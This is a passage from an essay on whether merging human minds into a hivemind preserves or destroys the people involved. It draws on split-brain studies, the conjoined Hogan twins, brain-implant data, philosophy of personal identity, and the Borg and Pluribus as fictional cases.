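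Sotala and Valpola call the person who results from joining Albert and Bob "Albob". Like C, who woke up after A and B fused, Albob may count as both of the original people or as someone new, depending on the theory of identity. They don't choose between the theories. They expect Albob to *feel* like both, because he remembers doing what each of them did. If he merges with more people, they expect his sense of being anyone in particular to fade. They also leave open whether forcing someone into a merger would be murder.

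In their most extreme scenario, memories spread by trade and theft until every mind has nearly all of them. By then, most people would have been absorbed, and minds would differ only in their basic goals. It might make more sense to talk about the goals than about the minds that hold them. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge with one devoted to Sweden's, and neither could later betray the deal.

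The scenario requires copying memories without copying values, and Sotala and Valpola admit that this may not be possible. It seems especially doubtful for the memories that matter most, since it is hard to see how someone could take on a soldier's memories of a war without any of the soldier's grief or hatred. Goals that seem shared may also turn out to differ. Two communists could merge, discover that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism, and then might want to separate.

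### Evidence from split-brain patients

The left hemisphere processes what is to the right of where the eyes are pointing, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. The right hemisphere processes what is to the left and controls the left hand. In experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, split-brain patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on the left, yet chose the matching object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand when the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why.

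This looks like two minds in one head, but de Haan and colleagues also report that patients behave normally in daily life and feel unchanged by the operation. Most cannot tell whether shapes on opposite sides match, but they can tell whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. They can also detect a flash anywhere in view and report its position with either hand or in words.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic findings in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was cut. In one test, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), the patients watched a screen where objects appeared in different places. They could tell whether an object was there, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. Whether they answered with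 the left hand, the right hand or in words made no difference, even when they felt confident. But they couldn't compare objects across the two sides of the screen. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) defended another explanation, cross-cueing. One hemisphere might pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which could be enough to indicate a position or identify one of a few familiar objects. Other researchers point to deeper brain connections that surgeons leave intact, or to each hemisphere's partial control of the arm on its own side. Pinto and Volz both co-wrote the 2020 review, which concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

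Later experiments with patient DDC, reported in *Visual integration across fixation*, fit both views. DDC was very poor at matching things on opposite sides of the point he was looking at, though he was very confident in his answers. When the task made him work slowly and deliberately, he could combine information from both sides. This might mean that his conscious thinking is still unified, but working slowly also gives two hemispheres more time to cue each other.

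Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients who had no corpus callosum left with a man called BT, who still had about a centimetre at the back because surgeons had to cut his operation short. BT was 22 at the time of the operation and was first tested about six years later.

In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the spot on the same hand or the matching spot on the other hand. In another, patients named objects by touch.

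| Patient | Corpus callosum left | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named with left hand |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing would give 20–25% on the touch test. TJ's result is the most convincing. She could find every touch within a hand but almost none across hands, and when she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then did it easily with her left.

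The other comparisons rest on very few trials. NR named only one object fewer than BT, but BT's score was statistically significant and NR's was not. Still, BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test, though the researchers had expected him to succeed only at the visual ones. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues also found widespread coordination between the hemispheres in brain scans of patients with part of the corpus callosum left, whereas cutting all of it severely disrupted that coordination.

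Bekir and colleagues take the results as support for the classic view, because none of their three complete cases could do what Pinto's patients did. But these tests measure what a patient can report or do. A patient would pass them whether the brain contained one subject or two that exchanged information well enough.

BT's case suggests that joining minds might take far fewer connections than a whole corpus callosum, and might happen more suddenly than Sotala and Valpola imagined. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold, since an earlier patient with perhaps an even smaller remnant did have some disconnections. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), Michael Miller, who worked on both 2025 studies, asks whether unified consciousness is all or nothing. If it is, a couple who cautiously added a few connections at a time might notice little until they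 were one mind.

However, BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation. His case is much better evidence of how few fibres can preserve or restore unity than of how many would create it between two people's brains. If Pinto is right that a patient remains one perceiver without any corpus callosum, then the corpus callosum is not what makes the two hemispheres one subject. Building one between two people might let them compare pictures but leave them two subjects.

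### Millions of fibres and a thousand electrodes

Sotala and Valpola estimated that the corpus callosum has 200–250 million fibres and guessed that joining two minds would take at least millions. *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections* gives about 200 million fibres in humans and 56 million in rhesus monkeys, while Fabri and Polonara (2023) give 200–800 million for humans.

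The human corpus callosum is roughly 7–10 centimetres long, so the centimetre that BT kept would contain 20–35 million fibres if they were evenly spread. They are not, so this is only a rough estimate.

Brain implants have far fewer channels. Sotala and Valpola cited a 2006 study in which an array of 96 electrodes let a paralysed man control a robotic hand. Neuralink's N1 implant, which a patient first received in January 2024, has 1,024. That is about one electrode for every 200,000 fibres in a whole corpus callosum, or one for every 20,000 in BT's remnant. Even a 2026 implant with ten times as many electrodes would have one for every 2,000 fibres in the remnant.

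The number of channels rose from 96 in 2006 to 1,024 in 2024, doubling about every five years. At that rate, implants would reach a million channels in the 2070s and 20 million around the end of the century. This projection rests on only two data points, and progress could be much faster, but Sotala and Valpola were optimistic to call the problem merely one of scaling up. In addition, the N1 was built to read signals from the brain, while a link between two people would also have to write them in a form the receiving brain could learn to use.

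Actual links between human brains are much slower. In 2019, three people played a game similar to Tetris through a system called BrainNet. Sirois, in *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, offers it as an example of technology that will soon connect our minds. Two players, the senders, could see the whole game and decided whether a falling block needed turning. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the rate. A magnetic coil on the third player's head then made that player see a flash of light for "turn" and no flash for "don't turn". This player, the receiver, made the final choice but could not see where the block had to fit.

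Five groups of three chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The senders also had a second turn to correct a mistake. But each message was a single yes or no, and the receiver understood it only because the experimenters had explained beforehand what a flash meant. The receiver learned what the senders had decided without sharing any of their experience of the game.

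### The Hogan twins

The closest thing to two joined brains is found in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in October 2006. Scans show a strand of tissue that seems to connect their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that relay signals from every sense except smell.

Most of the evidence about what passes between them is informal. Dominus (2011) spent five days with the family for *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* and reported that nobody had done a controlled study. Nine years later, the philosopher Tom Cochrane, who is not the twins' surgeon, Douglas Cochrane, noted in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) that there was still no thorough first-hand scientific report in an academic journal. His paper relies mainly on Dominus's article and on television documentaries.

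| Observation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A strand of tissue links the two brains | The surgeon's reading of scans |
| Light flashed in one girl's eyes produced a response at the back of her sister's brain | The surgeon's unpublished test at age two, in both directions |
| Krista guessed "robin" when Tatiana held a toy turkey that Krista couldn't see | One informal trial by their neurologist |
| One girl named toys only her sister could see, or pointed to where her sister was touched | Dominus, who also saw failures |
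| Each can move some of her sister's limbs | Television documentaries |
| They share tastes and emotions and talk silently | The family and the twins |

The flashing-light test is the best of these, though researchers have not published its results. The surgeon covered one girl's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at her sister. Some neuroscientists told Dominus that such electrodes cannot precisely locate the source of a response. The girls share a skull, so the electrodes might also have picked up some activity from the sister's brain. The date is also uncertain, as Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011) dates tests of this kind to only months after the birth.

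The family's stories are harder to check. Dominus writes that Krista likes ketchup and that Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it, but Cochrane reports the opposite preferences. According to Maclean's, the twins' silent exchanges became intermittent after a seizure, while their shared tastes seemed to grow stronger. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that one twin might guess what her sister sees from tiny movements she can feel. Such guessing would work better for a familiar toy than for an unexpected taste.

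Cochrane suggests testing the silent conversations by asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. Showing a random number to only one twin would be a better test, since both might have the same favourite. If her sister named it even a few times in ten attempts, luck would be a very poor explanation.

Even if most of the reports are true, the twins have not become one person. They have different personalities, they fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. When they were four and dressing in different colours, each announced, "I am just me." So the four questions about mergers have mixed answers. Each girl probably has her own experiences and certainly has her own character. But neither can fully refuse what comes from the other. When Krista bit into some chicken, Tatiana cried that it was "too yucky" and tried to hide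 under the table. Surgeons judged that separating them could be fatal.

The twins' brains have grown together since before birth, so their case is weak evidence about what would happen to adults. People born without a corpus callosum often lack the problems that split-brain patients have, apparently because a developing brain can organise itself around whatever connections it has. Two adults joined by the same strand of tissue might receive only noise through it.

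### How many subjects does a joined pair contain?

Cochrane considers whether the twins have one consciousness, two entirely separate ones, or two that overlap. He thinks the first is unlikely and argues for the third. If conscious content depends on activity in particular places in the brain, then activity connected to both girls could give them literally the same experience. A touch on Krista's cheek would produce one sensation that both girls feel. Each would also have experiences her sister lacked, such as controlling her own outer arm.

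Cochrane compares this to a musical note. One twin might hear a D with an F sharp while the other hears the same D with an F natural. The chords would sound different but share a note. One objection is that context changes how things seem, as when the same grey looks lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it. Cochrane answers that many such effects change how we interpret an experience rather than the experience itself, though he is less sure about the grey.

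The surgeon, however, thinks the visual signal divides at the thalamus and travels to each twin's own visual cortex, so the second girl sees the toy very slightly later than the first. If he is right, they have two similar experiences rather than one shared experience. The flashing-light test, taken at face value, supports this. Sharing seems more plausible for experiences that depend on the thalamus or the bridge itself, if any do.

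In *Combining Minds*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs gives a more general account of how minds could combine. The main difficulty is that several minds together don't seem to make a further mind. If twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, nobody has thought the whole sentence. In response to this "subject-summing problem", Roelofs proposes that a whole can inherit experiences from its parts. Just as I touch a wall when my hand does, a pair of people might feel a pain because one of them does. The pain would then belong to both the person and the pair, so Roelofs also has to defend the idea that subjects can share an experience.

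Inheritance alone would give the twelve people a collection of words. To think the sentence, the whole would also need its experiences to be unified. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, asks whether the experiences of different subjects can be unified. One objection is that unified experiences always form part of a larger experience, which needs a single owner. Roelofs replies that this is no obstacle if subjects can share some of their experiences.

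On this account, Albert and Bob could join without either ceasing to be a subject, and the whole they form could be a third subject. But this would be a weak sort of survival, because by the same reasoning each of Albert's hemispheres may already be a subject, and so may each hemisphere without a few of its cells. Albert would presumably also want to go on thinking his own thoughts and making his own decisions, and a part of Albob might do neither.

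Roelofs adds subjects, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, question whether we can always count them. They argue that, on many views that treat consciousness as a natural process, the processes behind it are too complex for subjects always to come in definite whole numbers. They ask whether there could be seven-eighths of a subject, 1.34 subjects, or something indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. They suggest that subjects might come in whole numbers only because of how vertebrates like us usually happen to be built.

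In *New in Draft* (2024), Schwitzgebel connects the paper with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected "the myth of selves as brain-pearls, particular, concrete, countable things". In an earlier paper, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023), Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe a mind based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which one artificial intelligence controls many human bodies. They treat this mind as a borderline case between a single mind and a group of individuals who communicate.

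A made-up measure shows what 1.34 subjects could mean. Suppose that Albert and Bob each have 100 experiences at some moment and that they share $s$ of them. Together they have $200-s$ different experiences, and we could define the number of subjects as

$$N=\frac{200-s}{100}=2-\frac{s}{100}.$$

With nothing shared, $N$ is 2. With everything shared, it is 1. It reaches 1.34 when they share 66 experiences.

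A critic could reply that this counts the wrong thing. Two 100-stop bus routes that share 66 stops are still two routes, not 1.34. Cochrane similarly sees the twins as two definite subjects who share some experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson need cases in which it is also unclear which experiences belong to the same subject. A half-finished merger might well be such a case. For example, some of Albert's thoughts might affect Bob's speech but not his memory, and others his memory but not his speech, so different tests for belonging to one subject would give different results.

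### What an indefinite number would do to the question of annihilation

If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, then at some stage as two subjects become one, there may be no fact about whether Albert's subject still exists, so better scanners couldn't settle the question. There would then be no moment when he was annihilated, much as no single cell made the difference in Parfit's series of operations.

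That does not make the merger safe. If the finished mind had one stream of experience and kept none of Bob's memories or character, Bob would be gone, even if nobody could say exactly when he disappeared. A number such as 1.34 also doesn't show how the loss is divided. It could mean that all of Albert and a third of Bob remain, or two-thirds of each. The difference matters to Bob, who would lose twice as much in the first case.

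Many people will find it impossible to accept that the number of subjects could be indefinite. A pain can be faint, but it seems that either someone feels it or nobody does. If that is true of every experience, there may always be a definite answer about who exists, even if nobody can discover it. A couple who joined their brains would then be taking a risk they could not measure. Schwitzgebel and Nelson can answer that our sense of what is possible comes from creatures with one well-connected brain each. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) point out in *Counting subjects* that we normally assume one conscious individual per animal, and that some people already question this for certain other species.

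BT's case suggests a more practical reply. If the mechanisms that unify a brain have a threshold, real mergers might pass through the unclear region quickly, so a pair would usually be plainly two minds or plainly one, and only rarely an indefinite number. But the Hogan twins seem to have lived for years in a state where scientists and philosophers do not know how many minds to count.

The uncertainty affects how to count pain as well as survival. In one documentary, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and moments later both girls howl together. When an interviewer asks who gets the headache, Tatiana says, "both of us". If each girl has her own headache, there is about twice as much pain as if one child had it. If they share a single headache, it is unclear whether to count it once or twice.

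## The Borg, and the case for joining a hivemind by choice

Tyler compared a merged world to the Borg of *Star Trek*, which many people still picture when they think of a hivemind. *Star Trek* is an American science-fiction series about the Federation, a union of planets that prizes individual freedom. The Borg are the Federation's most frightening enemy because they absorb the people they defeat into their collective mind instead of killing them.

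### The Borg and three drones who left

The Borg first appeared in the episode "Q Who?" in 1989. They are humanoids with machine parts whose brains are linked into one mind, the Collective. A member, called a drone, has a number instead of a name and says "we" instead of "I". The Collective grows by assimilation, capturing people of other species, putting machinery into their bodies and connecting their brains to its own. In the 1996 film *First Contact*, it tells its victims that resistance is futile and says, "We will add your biological and technological distinctiveness to our own."

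Drones' blank expressions are weak evidence that they feel nothing. Anders Sandberg points out in *We, Borg* that people whose minds were closely linked would already know each other's moods, so they would have no reason to smile. They could seem cold to outsiders and still have rich inner lives.

Some of the best-known Borg stories are about drones who leave. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg capture Jean-Luc Picard, captain of the starship *Enterprise*. They turn him into their spokesman, Locutus, and use what he knows to destroy a Federation fleet. His crew rescue him within days and cut his link to the Borg. In the next episode, "Family", he breaks down and tells his brother, "I should have been able to stop them."

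In "I, Borg" (1992), the same crew rescue an injured young drone. Cut off from the Collective, he is lonely at first. Then he makes a friend, accepts the name Hugh and begins to say "I". When Picard tests him by posing as Locutus and ordering him to help assimilate the ship, Hugh refuses. He later goes back to the Borg by choice, so that they won't hunt down his friends.

Seven of Nine, in *Star Trek: Voyager*, was a girl of about six called Annika Hansen when the Borg took her. She has been a drone for most of her life when Captain Kathryn Janeway cuts her link to the Borg in a 1997 episode. Seven demands to go back, and Janeway refuses.

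### Destroyed or suppressed

Picard's recovery rules out annihilation, at least within the story. His memories, character and loyalties return almost intact, so they must have survived somewhere while Locutus was speaking.

It is less clear whether Picard was awake during that time. His words to his brother suggest that he was, and that he struggled. But if he experienced nothing and his brain merely recorded what Locutus did, he would still wake up with those memories and his own conscience, and he might well feel the same guilt. Assimilation is a kind of imprisonment, and may be worse than death, if he was awake, but it is closer to sleepwalking if he was not.

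Hugh remembers no earlier life, so the person who says "I" at the end of the episode is new rather than recovered. Seven's case lies somewhere between the two. Janeway ends her life as a drone but cannot restore the childhood the Borg took from Annika. Annika's memories come back in pieces, but the woman who has them grew up in the Collective and owes it her skills, her habits and the name she still uses, which makes her case one of transformation.

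Scriptwriters decide whether a drone recovers, so these stories aren't evidence about real mergers. They do illustrate why undoing a merger depends on keeping track of which memories and character traits belong to each person.

Leaving may also do serious harm. In the *Voyager* episode "Survival Instinct" (1999), three former drones have escaped the Collective but still constantly hear each other's thoughts. Cutting the link between them would leave them about a month to live, and the only way to live longer is to become drones again. They are unconscious, so Seven has to choose for them, and she decides to cut the link.

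### A kinder hive

In *Pluribus*, a series by Vince Gilligan that began on Apple TV in November 2025, people are still joined by force, but the hivemind is much less menacing. Scientists use a signal from space to build a virus that joins almost everyone on Earth into one mind. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, an unhappy novelist, and they call the merged mind the Others. The Others will not kill even an insect, and they give the thirteen nearly anything they ask for. Gilligan has said he hopes viewers will wonder whether joining might not be so bad.

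Members share everything they know. RPTU's *The End of the 'I'* describes how a former restaurant waitress can now fly a plane, and how "we" has replaced "I". Members also share distress. When Carol shouts at one of them, the whole collective has something like a seizure, and millions of people die.

In Northeastern Global News' *In Apple TV’s ‘Pluribus,’ the biggest ethical dilemmas ‘are our fault’*, the philosopher John Basl says, "Everyone who has become part of the collective has died." He allows that what they became may have a better life, but says that if it happened to him, "it won't be me". He still finds it very understandable that a mother would want to join because her child has.

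Basl may be right about identity, but "died" suggests a more complete loss than the series shows. In *Pluribus*, an essay named after the series, Slavoj Žižek (2026) describes a scene in which Carol asks a joined man about her novels. He hesitates, then searches the collective memory for the minds of people who have read them. So the hive can apparently still tell whose memories are whose. That makes it more plausible that someone could separate the members again, as Carol hopes to do. Until then, the joined probably count as absorbed, because the hive uses their memories and skills but none of them seems to act as a separate person.

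In the last episode of the first season, Kusimayu, a young immune woman in Peru, chooses to join the hive so she can be with her family, who have already joined. They sing to her while she breathes in a virus made for her. As soon as she has joined, the singing stops, everybody leaves the village, and she ignores the young goat she loved. The hive presumably has her memories of the goat, but her attachment to it has gone or no longer affects what she does.

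Writers disagree about what the Others gain. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, in The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, credits them with ending war, violence, racism and sexism, but says this leaves them with "no personal uniqueness". He adds that the hive doesn't really care whether any individual survives as long as the colony does, which is how Tyler came to compare death to cutting toenails. Earp (2025), in *Should we be afraid of consensus?*, doubts that feeling content is enough for a good life. He cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would supply pleasant experiences forever, which many people say they would not enter.

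Žižek thinks the Others are not even content. He describes them as a lonely "mega-individual" that serves whoever sent the virus and is glad to see Carol because her mind is separate from its own. This is speculation about fictional characters, but any complete merger would raise the same problem, because a mind that had absorbed everyone would have nobody to talk to. Michigan Public (2025) observes that Carol is lonely too, even in a crowd, because the people around her are "drained of their particularities".

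### Force, sameness, exit and self

People who dislike the Borg may be objecting to several things. The Borg take people by force, make them alike, stop them from leaving and deprive them of a self. A merged future could have some of these features without the others.

| Hivemind | Force | Sameness | No exit | Loss of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Borg | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unless outsiders step in | Often only suppressed |
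| The Others in *Pluribus* | Yes, for nearly everyone | Mostly | Unclear | Apparently |
| Stapledon's planetary minds | Some members are bred for it | No | Not necessarily | No |
| A narrow hivemind that people choose | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The third row comes from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). In Sandberg's account, its advanced cultures form benevolent, spiritual planetary minds whose members are both parts of the whole and independent individuals. The essayist Venkatesh Rao writes in *Graph Minds* that he cannot think of any positive mainstream depiction of advanced collective thinking. Stapledon's depiction is positive, but his novel is hardly mainstream. Rao also notices that people enjoy losing themselves together in music and dance but dread doing so in thought.

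People could merge voluntarily, but probably not everyone would. If 99.9% of eight billion people accepted an invitation to join, eight million would still be outside. A hive that wanted no outsiders would then have to wait, persuade them or cheat. The Others cheat when Carol won't let them take the stem cells they need to convert her. They start making some from eggs she froze years earlier.

The members of a hivemind don't have to be alike, either. A body works because its organs differ, and Sandberg imagines hiveminds that combine humans, AI systems and simple programs. He thinks a hive that suppressed dissent would be prone to groupthink, losing touch with reality because nobody questioned its assumptions. But a hive of varied parts might still have only one character, as a person does, and the variety among people would then be lost.

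Whether members can leave depends on how deep the connection goes. Sandberg expects a shallow link to be reversible, although former members might struggle to understand or even remember what they thought while connected. With a deeper link, each member relies on the others for much of their thinking, so leaving would be like removing part of a brain. Members who have fused completely can't leave, because they no longer exist as separate individuals.

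So a fused future could do without force and sameness. But if it is fused in the strict sense, separate selves must end, and with them the ability to leave. A defence of the Borg that only makes joining voluntary doesn't prevent either loss.

### An invitation from a polite collective

Danaher and Petersen accept the challenge by imagining that a Borg-like collective visits Earth tomorrow and offers each person the choice to merge with it. They want readers to count a merged future among the desirable ones, without claiming it is the best. The visit also stands for the question, which they consider urgent, of whether people should welcome or resist how technology is already drawing them together.

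Danaher and Petersen say they will defend the narrow kind of hivemind, whose members have dissolved into the whole, as well as the broad kind, whose members are still agents. They think the two kinds differ by degree, but at the narrow extreme the members have no moral value of their own and nobody can recover them as separate beings. By this definition, the Borg do not fully qualify as a narrow hivemind, since Picard could be recovered.

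They first argue that people today should accept that some of their own values may be wrong, and be willing to consider or try others, because moral norms have changed enormously. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s, for example, would probably have endorsed slavery, legal torture and the denial of rights to women. The high importance that Western societies place on the individual is one value that may need to be reconsidered.

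Tim Christie argued in 2009 that a Borg-like society would be too alien for us to judge, because its morality would differ from ours so much "that it is hard to imagine". Danaher and Petersen answer that people could approach it gradually. For example, someone at a party might silently ask their husband to help them escape, and later a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. They add that individualism is fairly recent and local. Early Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self of the kind Western thought assumes.

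This argument gives us a reason to think about hiveminds, but hardly a reason to join one. In most of its examples of moral change, people came to protect individuals they had previously sacrificed to someone else's interests. A society can also abandon a new value if its members regret it, but a narrow hivemind would remove the people who could report that the experiment had failed. And a series of small, attractive steps can lose as much as one large step, as in the case of the person who loses 5% of their psychological links each year.

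### Who receives the four goods

Danaher and Petersen go on to argue that a hivemind would provide four things people already value.

One argument for joining a hivemind is that it would deepen intimacy. Even lovers, the anthropologist Ernest Becker wrote, keep "bumping up against each other with their exteriors", and shared experience would remove that barrier. One might object that intimacy requires two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a broad hivemind could keep some individuality, and that in any case the idea of intimacy gives lovers no reason to stop before the barrier is completely gone.

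But intimacy is a relation, so it disappears when one side does. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that linked people would understand each other as the brain's hemispheres do, "intimately and efficiently". Hemispheres exchange a great deal, but nobody thinks that having two of them makes a person less lonely. Žižek quotes the Christian writer G. K. Chesterton: "Love desires personality; therefore love desires division." A couple who could share experiences and then return to separate minds might well be closer than any couple today. After a complete merger there would be no couple, so only the broad hivemind could offer this intimacy.

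*Solving problems.* People depend on knowledge that no individual could hold, and scientific discoveries now take larger and larger teams. Danaher and Petersen conclude that we will need more rational unity, meaning shared beliefs and aims, to keep making progress. They answer the objection that achievements matter only when individuals achieve them by arguing that finding a cure for cancer is far more important than who finds it.

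That is true, but a cure for cancer matters because of the patients. Suppose a thousand researchers dissolve into one mind that finds the cure. Millions of people outside it benefit, and the researchers have made a sacrifice that others may admire. If all the patients have dissolved into the hive too, the cure only helps the hive repair some of its bodies. The full benefit therefore depends on many people not joining. The argument also depends on a fused mind searching better than a group, but fusion could destroy the variety of approaches that makes groups good at searching.

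*Impartiality.* Individuals favour themselves. Parfit wrote that he felt closer to other people when he stopped believing that there was a deep fact about his own identity. Some Buddhists similarly think that attachment to the self leads to greed, pride and jealousy. Danaher and Petersen say that a hivemind in which everyone is part of one whole would achieve "a perfected form of impartial altruism".

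Altruism, however, is concern for someone else. A hive that looks after all its parts is looking after itself, as a selfish man does when he puts a plaster on his own finger. It may favour itself over outsiders as much as any individual does. The Borg are merciless to everyone else, and the gentle Others are building a transmitter to infect more planets. Parfit's example also counts against the conclusion, because he escaped his tunnel by changing his beliefs and remained a separate person. Danaher and Petersen concede that individualism is also a source of virtues such as courage, care and charity, and that someone who keeps the "illusion" of a self can live a good life.

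On the usual secular theories, a life has meaning if it contains satisfaction, achieves something of objective value, or both. Following the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan, Danaher and Petersen argue that none of these theories requires a single, separate self, so a collective could satisfy them too. Nozick thought people find meaning by going beyond their limits, either by connecting with something that stays outside them or by becoming part of a larger whole. Joining a hivemind would do the second. It might also offer a much longer life, much as a company can outlive its founders.

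But a founder whose company outlives him is still dead and leaves only a legacy, which people can already do without merging. Danaher and Petersen show that the collective's existence could be meaningful, but not that joining would give meaning to the life of the person who joins. Joining might do that in the way that dying for a cause can. Their argument is much stronger for people who continue to exist as members, because they knowingly take part in a larger project, have gone beyond their old limits, and are still there to find that worthwhile.

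In all four cases, then, the original people benefit most clearly while they still exist. Danaher and Petersen come close to accepting this when they answer objections by pointing out that members might keep some individuality. That is a fair defence of the broad hivemind, but they set out to defend the narrow kind. They also answer that good experiences and achievements have value no matter whose they are. Someone who believes that has a reason to want the hive to exist, but it is the same kind of reason they would have to want a happy stranger to exist.

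### Whether people could stop being individuals

Danaher and Petersen then take up three objections, the first of which is that individuality is not ours to give up. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1989 that the unity of a person comes from the need to act. Someone who wants both to stay at a party and to go to bed has only one body, so they must settle on a single plan, which requires deliberating from a single point of view. Groups such as nations can also be agents, but Korsgaard thinks the need for unity is even more pressing within one body, which is "as things stand" the basic kind of agent. Christie adds that each human is a separate living organism, that humanity is not a superorganism like a hive of bees, and that our moral practices developed around these facts.

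Danaher and Petersen give four replies. First, human culture already resembles a hive, because we build things that no individual fully understands. Second, some people do not feel much like lasting individuals. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, describes himself as a succession of short-lived selves. Third, Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on current technology. Fourth, a hivemind might be a larger individual, and the values of individualism would then transfer to it.

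The reply about technology is the best of these. A mind with a thousand bodies could send one to bed and leave another at the party, so it would have much less need to choose. But the example of Strawson misses Korsgaard's point. Even if he has many selves over a lifetime, each has to decide what his one body does next.

Her argument also suggests that some individuality would persist in any hive with bodies. A body in a burning house has to move before the rest of the hive has considered the matter. Sandberg expects distant members, with their slower connections, to act more as individuals. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, wonder whether a fully merged couple with bodies in two different places could find their way around at all. A hive of emulations might avoid these problems.

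The reply about larger individuals is too large a concession. If the values of individualism transfer to the hive, then people lose their freedom and dignity to it, and the hive's freedom doesn't make them free any more than a country's sovereignty makes its citizens free.

Another objection is that regimes that put the collective first, such as communist ones, sacrificed millions of people and wrecked economies. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes never tried to create a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and achieve equality, and nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. Past attempts at unity may also have failed because people could not stop being individuals, and technology might remove that obstacle.

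The answer works for the end state, since a hive whose members had really stopped being separate individuals would have no dissidents to suppress. It is weaker for the transition, when some people would have merged and others would not, and the merged group might be richer and better coordinated than the rest. People would still have separate interests that could be sacrificed, and someone would have to decide how much pressure on them was acceptable. Danaher and Petersen reject both coercion and the utopian idea that a few sacrifices along the way are tolerable, but keeping to that would take institutions as well as good intentions.

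### Consent, slavery and suicide

The remaining objection is about consent. One version is that consent makes no sense here, because it is a rule for individuals and a hivemind has none. Danaher and Petersen reply that most people still live among individuals and should follow the rules for individuals at least until the change is well advanced. The other version is that nobody can validly agree to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly agree to slavery. They answer that slavery is terrible partly because the slave keeps a sense of individuality but loses the freedom to act on it. Members of a hivemind that preserves enough individuality should be free to withdraw, while a hivemind that dissolves individuality would leave nobody to be enslaved.

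This reply assumes that no separate will survives joining, which may not be true of Picard. If he was awake inside Locutus, he was a slave in this sense, with his own will and no power to use it. Anyone considering joining would need to know whether the process dissolves people or locks them in. That could be very hard to tell from outside, since the hive would speak with one voice in both cases and would probably report that everyone was happy. Zohny and Savulescu describe a related danger for couples, in which one mind dominates the pair's speech and actions while the other is "locked out".

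Danaher and Petersen think joining a hive that dissolves its members is more like voluntary euthanasia or suicide, which also bring about "the death of the self". They argue that if people can rationally consent to die, especially for something much more valuable such as an end to suffering, they can rationally consent to join. In a footnote they add that joining may be easier to permit than suicide, because parts of the person, including some sentience, would continue inside the hive.

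This is a surprising concession from advocates of joining, and it shows that the outcome they defend is usually absorption, or annihilation if the hive keeps nothing that mattered to the person. In a small group, the outcome could be transformation. Danaher and Petersen count any two merged people as a society, and each of the two might be strongly connected to the person who results, as in Parfit's fusions. A hive of a million equals might remember each member's life, but no member's character could influence it much.

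The comparison with euthanasia supports joining a hivemind less than it seems to. People usually accept euthanasia because the patient's remaining life would be bad for the patient. A healthy person who joins a hivemind gives up a life that is probably good, and so is more like someone who dies for a cause. Others may respect that choice, but they would want to be very sure the cause was real and nobody had pressured the person into it.

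The parts of a person that continue in the hive are not obviously a comfort either. An organ donor may be glad that her heart will keep beating in someone else, but the heart feels nothing. If some of a person's sentience continues, it may include their fears and griefs, with no person left who could do anything about them. Whether that is better than no part of them continuing depends on how the hive treats its parts, and the person has no say in that after joining.

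Zohny and Savulescu also compare merging with euthanasia, but they think the speed of the merger matters. A rapid merger that breaks someone's psychological connections would be "a kind of death" of that identity, while a gradual one may let the original identities persist. The distinction seems fragile, because a gradual merger can pass Parfit's test every night and still end with the same person as a rapid one. The one real advantage of a gradual merger is that the person can stop halfway.

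People who had begun to merge would stop only if they wanted to. In *Merging Minds*, which responds partly to Danaher and Petersen, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) distinguish links between people who remain separate from links that create a new joint entity. They warn that a direct link between brains could produce new desires or intentions whose origin is unclear. A member who wants to go deeper might have got that wish from the person they are linked to. This weakens Danaher and Petersen's sensible advice to try moderate degrees of union first, because the trial may change the person who has to judge it.

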